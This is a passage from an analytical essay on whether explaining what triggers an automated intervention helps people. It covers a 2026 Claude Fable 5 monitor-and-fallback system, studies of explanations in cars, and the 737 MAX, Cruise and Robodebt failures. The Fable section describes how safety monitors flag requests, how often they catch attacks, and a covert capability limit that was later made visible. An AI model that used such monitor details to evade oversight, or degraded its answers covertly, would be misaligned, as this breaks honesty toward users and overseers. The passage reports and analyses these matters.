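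Safety engineers also commonly rank protective measures by how much they rely on somebody behaving correctly. Removing a hazard comes first, then physical barriers, then warnings and instructions. For the agent with access to a bank account, the strongest measure would be to remove its ability to make transfers. An AgentSpec rule that stops transfers to strangers is weaker because it depends on an accurate list. A rule that asks the user to confirm also depends on the user's attention, and an instruction in the prompt depends on the language model following it.

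This ranking is based on what each measure depends on, so a weaker measure can still do well in a particular test. In Chatterji and colleagues' table, for example, adding safety rules to the prompt prevented every harmful answer but led to 83 unnecessary refusals. That result came from one model's behaviour on 200 requests, and nothing forces the model to follow the rules on the next request. Readability is also separate from assurance, since the instruction in the prompt is the easiest of these measures to read but gives the least assurance.

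### When Claude Fable 5 hands over to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one language model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra monitors, went to the general public. Anthropic said at the launch that an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place when the monitors detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model. The user is told when this happens.

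Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, describes how the cybersecurity gate works. A probe screens all traffic using the model's activations. If it flags a conversation, a second language model trained as a classifier checks it too, and the two results together determine whether the gate blocks it. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers when a conversation is blocked. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default, with a general category for the reason, but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

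Anthropic has published the topics, the stages of the gate and the model that takes over, but the gate itself is opaque. "Related to cybersecurity" describes what the monitors are meant to detect, but two neural networks make the decision. The description is also only a rough guide to what they decide, because Anthropic deliberately made the monitors cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In its early data, they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

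The response is opaque too, since Opus is also a neural network. Opus's main advantage is that it can do less damage. In a test with 16 steps towards a working attack on browser software, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. The handover therefore works somewhat like a response limit, although it limits the skill behind the answer rather than any particular act. The fallback controller in a Simplex system, by contrast, comes with a proof that it can keep the machine safe.

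On the same test, the monitors flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This evidence comes from testing the monitors and did not require explaining the monitors' decisions. Monitors can still miss harmful behaviour, and Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

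At first, one safeguard was hidden from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that according to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Fable would still answer requests about developing the most advanced AI models, but less well, and users would not know. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. It also points out that this conflicted with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model should make clear when it is failing to help.

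AI researchers and developers objected strongly. Anthropic apologised, told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. The 11 June system card describes a handover to an Opus model for these requests as well.

Readers of the original paragraph knew which topic triggered the safeguard and roughly what it did, but they could not tell whether a particular weak answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake by the model. Publishing the trigger does not show users when it has fired, which they need to know when deciding whether to rely on an answer. The visible handover gives them this information without making either neural network easier to understand.

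Anthropic has since changed both what triggers a switch and how flagged requests are handled. With Fable 5.1, it began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 still takes over for offensive cybersecurity, while the newer Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI. Neither answers requests that try to extract the model's reasoning.

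The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Opus answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The monitors check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything about the listed topics.

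## Does being told the reason for an intervention help the people involved?

The studies of NEXUS and the three-level shield trees did not test their explanations on people. Other researchers have tested simpler explanations, often a sentence or a picture given to someone in a simulated car. People who learn why a car intervened might like the car more, drive better, predict its next move or notice that it is about to make a mistake. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others.

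### "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, came closest to testing the effect of telling people only what triggered an intervention. They had 64 university students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, where the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Obstacle ahead", which names the trigger. Another heard "Car is braking", which names the action. A third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. The researchers call the first message "why" and the second "how", but neither explains the computation behind the braking.

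Students who heard what triggered the car's action, whether or not they also heard what the action was, gave the car higher acceptance scores (24.32 against 21.35). These scores combined ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed.

The researchers also recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding. Only the number of times the car strayed over the edge of the road differed significantly. Students who heard only the action message strayed most, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages strayed least, 1.06 times, but they also reported more negative feelings. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

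Students who heard only the trigger liked the car more than students who heard nothing, but there was no measurable difference in how often they left the road. According to the paper's abstract, the "why" message "led to better driving performance", but this is true only compared with the message "Car is braking". *When2Talk* (2026) makes the same comparison in a more recent summary of the field, which states that reasons can improve understanding and trust relative to descriptions of the action alone.

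There are also reasons to be cautious about the statistics. The paper describes the acceptance and emotion scores as averages of ratings from 1 to 10, yet the reported means run from 11.75 to 24.32. The scores are probably sums, in which case the difference in acceptance is about 0.7 points per adjective. Higher emotion scores are supposed to be more positive, but the group described as feeling worst scored 15.57, while the score described as most positive is 11.75. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for emotion, but its test statistic gives about 0.018. For leaving the road, it reports a p-value below 0.01, but the correct value is about 0.011. If there were no real effects on six independent measures, at least one would still pass the usual 5 per cent test about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

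The car in this experiment also had only one response, which was to brake. Once students had learned this, they could tell from "Obstacle ahead" what would happen as well as why. Koo and colleagues similarly say that a short reason works if the driver already understands what action it implies. The invented car might brake, swerve left or swerve right, so a driver could not tell from the same two words which it would do.

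### What people like and what they learn

Trust can rise without any explanation. In *Learning Racing From an AI Coach* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), 41 novices watched an AI drive a simulated racetrack and then drove it themselves. One group got no explanation. The second heard where the car was going, such as "to the left edge of the track", and the third also heard why. The fourth heard the reasons but saw the car's path as a green line on the track. Trust in the coach rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between them.

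Their driving did differ. The second and fourth groups moved about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal line than the group without explanations. The third group did not improve significantly, and its members complained of too much information. The second group also gained about 9 miles per hour less in top speed than the group without explanations, perhaps because it concentrated on position. Measuring only trust would have missed these differences. No group heard reasons alone, so the experiment can't show what reasons contribute without a description of the action.

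People have clear preferences about the reasons they are given. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop et al., 2025), 54 people wrote explanations of how a car behaved in short animations, and 382 others rated them. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, for example that it stopped to keep pedestrians safe. Raters also found such explanations more helpful for judging when to trust the car. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict what the car would do, so the ratings don't show whether readers could correctly judge when to trust it.

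Participants gave slightly lower ratings to explanations of what would have changed the car's behaviour, such as "if there were no pedestrians, the car would have sped up". These explanations nearly state a trigger. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations of this type improved people's predictions, including an experiment by Celar and Byrne with an algorithm that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Unlike the invented car's behaviour, that algorithm's decision depends entirely on a threshold, so learning about the threshold is enough to predict it.

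Passengers want to know more than what triggered an intervention. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people driving videos, told them that the car drove itself, and collected more than 300 questions. People wanted to know what had happened and what such cars can do in general, and they disputed some of the car's decisions. In a second study, 83 people took a quiz about similar videos. The median score was 65.07 for those who had read a written explanation and 56.74 for those who had only watched. Letting people ask questions without the written explanation did not improve scores significantly, partly because only 42 per cent of their questions were about the events in the video. The quiz tested whether people understood what had just happened, which is useful after a crash but different from knowing what the car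 will do next.

### Predicting the next action

Researchers can directly test how well people predict an AI by pausing it and asking them what it will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with 29 people and a simulated rescue team. Their method imitates the AI with a decision tree, finds the conditions that lead to the current action, and uses a language model to put them into plain English. With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were four times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with rival explanations based on examples of the AI's behaviour. This implies that the rival explanations were worse than none.

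Participants showed no significant preference for the better type of explanation. Some recognised that the other explanations did not match the AI's strategy but still liked them as much or more. Participants also couldn't reliably detect false statements.

Even the better explanations could fail to help predict the AI's next action. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model make predictions. For one type of behaviour, when the AI was about to complete its current goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly in 40 per cent of cases with the explanation and 65 per cent without any information about the AI's behaviour. The conditions behind one action revealed little about the next. There were only 20 cases of each kind, but the invented car's trigger also reveals little about what the car will do next.

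Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanations that show what an AI reacts to but not how it reacts. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. The AI's choice depended on whether one section of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay highlighted that section, and people had to work out how the AI used it from practice rounds with feedback. In some groups, the researchers shifted the overlay so that it only partly covered the relevant section.

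| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions (50% = guessing) | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Knowing where to look was not enough for most participants. Even with a perfectly placed overlay, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, and 11 of those 23 could not state the rule. In the two worst groups, 40 and 37 per cent still said they understood how the AI worked, although they did little better than guessing.

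Those answers are a reason not to rely on people's own ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, asked participants whether they felt able to anticipate an AI's next moves and treated their answers as a measure of trust. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings were related to actual accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and users usually can't check whether they are.

Explanations can improve both satisfaction and understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) found that explanations raised satisfaction and helped people work out why an AI was failing. In one scenario, 86 per cent identified the cause with an explanation, compared with 33 per cent without one. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found similar satisfaction with three types of explanation, even though people's willingness to hand a task to the AI varied by type.

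### Noticing that the car has missed something

Announcing what triggered an intervention has a weakness as a safety measure. If the car's sensors miss a lorry, the driver never hears "Obstacle ahead", although that is when an explanation would be most useful.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Awareness to Intent* that a continuous display could help. They put 48 drivers in a simulated car that repeatedly failed, without warning, to deal with a hazard. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, so a missing box could reveal a mistake. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays, or neither.

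The boxes alone increased drivers' self-rated awareness of the situation, while the planned path increased their trust. Drivers who saw both reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, possibly because the display was too crowded. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85 per cent of the events. A statistical model suggested that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, as more aware drivers took over more often. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended.

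Another worry is that trust increased in a car that was about to fail. Drivers may have valued the display for showing them the mistake, but trust can make people less likely to question a system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites another study in which people handled the AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

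### Mode confusion

Pilots have long worked with automation whose status they can see but whose behaviour they can't always predict. An autopilot has several modes that fly the aircraft differently, and the cockpit displays show which one is active. Mode confusion occurs when pilots lose track of the active mode or don't know what it will do next, including when it will switch to another mode by itself. Pilots who describe such incidents ask questions like "What is it doing now?" One chapter of a NASA report by Sarter and Woods (1993) is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

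Suppose a pilot enters "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 140 knots would mean losing about 800 feet per minute. If the autopilot is in a mode where the same digits set the rate of descent, the aircraft will lose 3,300 feet per minute instead. The pilot knows that the autopilot is on and why it is descending, but is wrong about how. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as a joint failure of person and machine. The person has lost track of the mode, and the machine responds to the same input differently in each one.

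A driver of the invented car could have the same problem. A light labelled "emergency system active" would show which component has control, but not whether turning the wheel will override it. People who don't know that a function exists are even worse off, as many pilots were with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The missing experiment

The case for telling people only the trigger is therefore fairly weak. Telling them can make a system more acceptable, and it should help them predict decisions that the rule fully determines. But none of these experiments directly tested whether it helps them predict what an opaque policy will do once it has control.

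A better test could extend the experiment by Koo and colleagues to a car that sometimes brakes and sometimes steers. Researchers would tell some drivers the trigger, some the likely response, some both and some neither. They would then pause the simulation at intervals and ask drivers whether the car was about to intervene, what it would do and how sure they were. Some trials should include an obstacle that the sensors miss. Drivers who knew the trigger would probably be better at predicting whether the car was about to intervene. If they were also more confident about what it would do, but no more accurate, the explanation could make them less safe.

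## When has a clear trigger hidden a harmful response?

Accident inquiries can supply evidence that the experiments lack, because investigators can reconstruct what a system did after it took control and find out who had understood it beforehand. Three cases are well documented: the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, a driverless car in San Francisco, and Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments. An engineer or official could have described each system's trigger in a sentence, but that description would have given little hint of the harm that followed.

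The aircraft software and Robodebt followed fixed rules and contained no neural network. They show what can happen when people don't disclose or analyse a response, which is a different problem from a response that nobody can understand. All three cases are also disasters chosen with hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how often such systems go wrong.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), this makes the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder.

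MCAS originally had a simple trigger. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, it activated when a pilot was flying manually, the wing flaps were up, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed.

MCAS's response takes longer to describe than its trigger. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second by up to 2.5 degrees, depending on the flight conditions, so the largest movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, but MCAS reset when they released the switches. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the stabiliser again five seconds later, regardless of how far it had already turned.

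Suppose MCAS turns the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot turns it back 2 degrees. The stabiliser is half a degree out of position after one round and 5 degrees out after ten, although no movement was larger than the first. Each correction by the pilot allows MCAS to activate again, so it can activate more times if the pilot gives the switch many short presses than if the pilot holds it until the aircraft is back in balance.

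The FAA listed the faults in this design as separate safety issues:

- **The sensor.** MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.
- **The repetition.** While a false reading lasted, MCAS could repeat its command after every correction by the pilot.
- **The authority.** Repeated commands could turn the stabiliser so far that pilots could no longer counter it by pulling on the column.

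Only the sensor problem concerns the trigger alone. An engineer could have fixed it and left the system just as dangerous whenever something else activated it by mistake.

### The two crashes

In October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening. He told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the switches.

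A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day, 29 October. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Near the end, the flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the control column.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

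The first two Lion Air flights had the same faulty sensor, trigger and software. One important difference was that somebody on the first flight worked out how to stop the response. After the crash, the FAA concluded from the first flight that an average crew that didn't know about the fault could work out the problem and use existing procedures. That conclusion seems to have been too optimistic, since the crew had needed help from a third pilot.

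More information didn't prevent the second crash either. In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movements, and Boeing sent them technical details of MCAS a few days later. The software stayed the same, and pilots who had received this information still had to recognise the problem among several warnings and act before the forces on the controls became too great.

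### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally intended MCAS to act only at higher speeds, in manoeuvres rare on passenger flights, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, test pilots found that it also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

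Indonesian investigators later tested the software in a simulator. After two activations that the pilot did not correct, the control column became too heavy to move. Two of the largest movements add up to 5 degrees, which would have taken more than eight activations under the original limit.

Few people outside Boeing had an accurate account of both the trigger and the new response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a 2014 presentation in which Boeing told Southwest Airlines that MCAS would push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a trigger value, and that pilots would see a "small amount of trim wheel movement". That may have been a fair description of the version Boeing was planning then, but two years later the trigger covered more situations and the movement could be four times as large.

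Most pilots didn't receive even the early description. On 30 March 2016, within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. In the request, Boeing described MCAS as operating far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing employee who made the request knew about it.

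Boeing denies hiding the change from regulators. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign authorities about the low-speed version many times, and that FAA staff had observed it during test flights. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or an important safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Some people at the FAA could therefore have seen the new version working while others approved documents about the old one.

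In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, so the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information. According to the case summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the deception concerned the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate, which is part of the trigger. The trigger was clear to the engineers who wrote it, but the training group had a wrong version and most pilots had none. The usual account, in which everyone knew when MCAS would act but not how, is therefore too generous.

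Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had designed the aircraft so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. In 2013, employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact".

### What Boeing's engineers already knew

In a simulator test in 2012, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic", the aviation safety term for a failure expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Another pilot had responded in about four seconds. Boeing recorded both results in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that it gave them to the FAA.

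Engineers also asked about the faults that the FAA later listed. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer who discussed this with colleagues saw no safety problem, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Another engineer wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty.

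Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 decided that no redesign was needed to deal with a false sensor reading. Boeing later said that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and believed that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. Boeing told the FAA in a presentation after the first crash that these experts and pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single activation.

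The engineers had foreseen unwanted MCAS movements but misjudged their consequences. They expected pilots to treat the movements like a runaway stabiliser, a fault pilots train for, and to react within about four seconds. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other alarms, including false warnings about speed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these together.

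Some people within the company didn't understand the response either. Every line of the software was available for inspection, but the chief project engineer, who approved the design, told the committee that at the time he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow reaction by pilots could be catastrophic.

Boeing had already built a more restrained version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft for the US Air Force. That version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation, has less power to push the nose down, and switches off when the pilot pulls back on the column. A one-sentence description of the trigger could make the two systems sound almost identical. Boeing therefore knew how to build such limits, but the two systems control different aircraft, so we can't tell from this comparison how many lives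 the extra limits would have saved.

### What the repair changed

After the first crash, Boeing first worked on the conditions for activating and resetting MCAS. Better conditions would have dealt with the false sensor reading and the repeated activation, but they would not by themselves have limited how far the stabiliser could turn. As testing continued, the FAA reviewed the system more broadly, and the final repair changed both the trigger and the response.

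MCAS now compares the two sensors and doesn't activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and releasing the trim switches no longer resets it. If pilots interrupt MCAS while it is moving the stabiliser, it may resume, but only up to the total movement allowed for a single activation. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS moves the stabiliser back.

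The new software also stops MCAS while pilots can still raise or lower the nose with the column alone. Boeing says MCAS can never command more than the crew can counteract by pulling back. This limits the response itself, because it applies even if the trigger is wrong.

The FAA's requirements for the repair explain why it wanted both kinds of change. One was that a single faulty sensor must not activate MCAS. Another was that if MCAS was activated by mistake anyway, pilots must still be able to control the aircraft with basic techniques. A third was that safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. During the review, the FAA and Boeing also found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser without any sensor error. Comparing the sensors would not have prevented that, so Boeing added a separate monitor to detect and stop wrong commands.

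The FAA also required new training and manuals, so pilots now learn what MCAS does as well as when it acts.

### Seven seconds in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her too, stopped, and then moved again with her trapped underneath. The timeline below comes from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

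| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and classes the event as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's cameras and microphones |
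| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car's software pulled it over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the term does not mean the risk is as low as possible. Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, but almost any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car.

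The trigger for pulling over therefore depended on the type of collision, which the software misclassified. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had a poor view of the area right beside the car. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian after the first driver hit her, and a map error contributed to the decision to move. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't identify them as part of a person.

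The response had no effective check. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, which left no time for anyone to intervene. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. If it had waited ten seconds, they would have had a chance to see or hear what had happened and keep it still. Koopman recommends a short wait like this, and says that a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

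The car eventually stopped because her body was resisting its movement and a wheel began to spin. The software treated this as a fault in the car's motion and never recognised that the car was dragging a person. Without that fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise had been under pressure to get stationary cars out of the way after critics complained about its vehicles blocking streets and obstructing emergency services. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. A rule to stay put after every collision would cause more traffic jams, but it would be safer when the car misidentified what it had hit.

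Some of the harm occurred before the car began to pull over. As the pedestrian first crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Braking immediately when she re-entered the lane would have avoided the impact. Better rules for pulling over would have prevented the dragging but not these earlier mistakes.

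### What Cruise told the regulators

The remote staff in Arizona, who worked for a contractor, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco established it from their data at 3:45 the next morning. By the time the company met regulators and journalists later that day, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about it.

Some outsiders learned more about the dragging than others. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates the safety of driverless cars in the state, says Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that the department found out from another agency. Cruise's investigators blamed an unreliable internet connection during the video and the company's failure to mention the dragging in the discussion. The federal road safety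 regulator reportedly received the full video, but Cruise didn't show all of it in their meeting or talk about the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to that regulator also left out the dragging.

Journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact. It accurately showed what triggered the robotaxi's response but left out the response itself. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the robotaxi had only failed to stop in time.

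On 24 October, the state suspended Cruise's permits. On 2 November, the company reported the dragging to the federal regulator in writing and recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update mainly improves how the car chooses between staying still and pulling over. Koopman's proposed wait would offer protection even when the software chooses wrongly.

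Koopman's account also has limits. The technical report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how a simple calculation can do widespread harm. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency compared the income people declared while receiving benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch triggered a request for the person to explain it, often several years after the period in question. If the person didn't reply or couldn't provide old payslips, the system usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of employment. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of the difference.

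The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging their earnings could produce a debt they didn't owe. For example, a hypothetical shop worker stays with the same employer all year but works irregular shifts. She has no work for 13 fortnights, receiving a $500 benefit in each, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, when she claims nothing. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200.

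| | Actual fortnights on benefits | The same fortnights after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit at that income | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The trigger also worked as intended, because it detected a real mismatch between the $26,000 her employer had reported for the year and the zero income she had declared while on benefits. The false debt comes entirely from the averaging. The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits for part of a year because their income is uneven.

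Before Robodebt, staff investigated a limited number of mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme kept much the same trigger but replaced most of that investigation with an automatic calculation. It also moved the work of disproving the debt to the person who received the letter.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and officials later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. People could see from the first letters that their records didn't match, but the letters didn't make clear how the agency would calculate a debt if people didn't respond.

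The scheme demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of them. A mismatch could still prompt an enquiry, but the agency now needed other evidence before it could demand money. The government therefore changed the response but kept the basic trigger.

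### False triggers or harmful responses?

To apportion the blame, we can imagine repairing only one part of each system and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

| | Fault in the trigger | Fault in the response | Would repairing only the trigger have prevented the harm? | Would repairing only the response have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor showed a high angle of attack | Nose-down movements repeated and added up | Yes, in these two crashes | Probably |
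| Cruise | The software mistook a run-over for a side impact | The car moved without waiting or checking underneath | Yes, the dragging | Yes, the dragging |
| Robodebt | An innocent mismatch looked like an overpayment | Averaging assigned income to the wrong fortnights | No | Yes, the false debts |

For the 737 MAX, comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS inactive on both flights. Strictly limiting its movements would probably have prevented the crashes too, because the crews would have faced a single nose-down push that they could counter with the column. We can't be certain, since the faulty sensors would still have set off the other alarms. The Cruise case is similar, except that neither fix would have prevented the first impact.

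Robodebt is different because the fault lay mostly in the response. No adjustment to the trigger could have made the debts accurate. The agency could have sent fewer letters by ignoring small mismatches, but even a very large mismatch could be innocent, because an annual total doesn't show in which fortnights a person earned the money.

A trigger can fail in ways that its designers haven't thought of, so the false triggers in the other two cases don't necessarily mean that most of the effort should go into better triggers. Boeing's engineers believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor was faulty, and Cruise's staff described the sequence of events before their car's impact as an "insane hypothetical". Designers can limit a system's response without predicting the particular mistake. They only have to accept that the system will sometimes act when it shouldn't, and ask how much damage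 it could then do.

Explaining the trigger more widely would have helped some of the people involved. Pilots who knew that MCAS existed would have had a better chance of recognising it, but they would also have needed to know that it could start again after each correction and how to switch it off. Robodebt's recipients already knew about the mismatch, but they needed to know about the averaging to challenge the debt. The pedestrian in San Francisco couldn't have used an explanation of the trigger or the response.

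None of these cases is direct evidence of a readable trigger giving control to a neural network that then caused the harm. Anyone with the design documents for MCAS could have traced what it would do if a sensor kept showing a high angle of attack, and a payroll clerk could have checked Robodebt's calculation by hand. Cruise's car did use machine learning to predict the pedestrian's path, but Koopman attributes the dragging to poor tracking, a wrong classification, a map error and a decision to move too soon, and doesn't trace it to a learned policy that chose a harmful action.

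An opaque policy would arguably have made matters worse. If experienced engineers misjudged a repeating command that takes a paragraph to explain, they could more easily overlook one that a neural network had learned. But simple rules can also be dangerous, because people may assume they already understand them. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, so the FAA gave it less scrutiny. A neural network with the same control over the stabiliser would probably have received more.

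## What must be explained to a person affected by an automated decision?

People who received Robodebt letters learned what had triggered the letters but not how their debts were calculated. Laws in Europe and the United States give people a right to reasons for some automated decisions. The example of a hypothetical lender can show whether explaining only the trigger would satisfy those laws.

A lender publishes one rule. It approves a loan automatically if the repayments would take up to 30 per cent of the applicant's income, and sends every other application to a neural network, which approves some and refuses others. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month asks for a loan with monthly repayments of €1,000, or 40 per cent of her income. The network refuses it, mainly because her credit file wrongly lists her as having lived at her address for six months, when she has lived there for six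 years.

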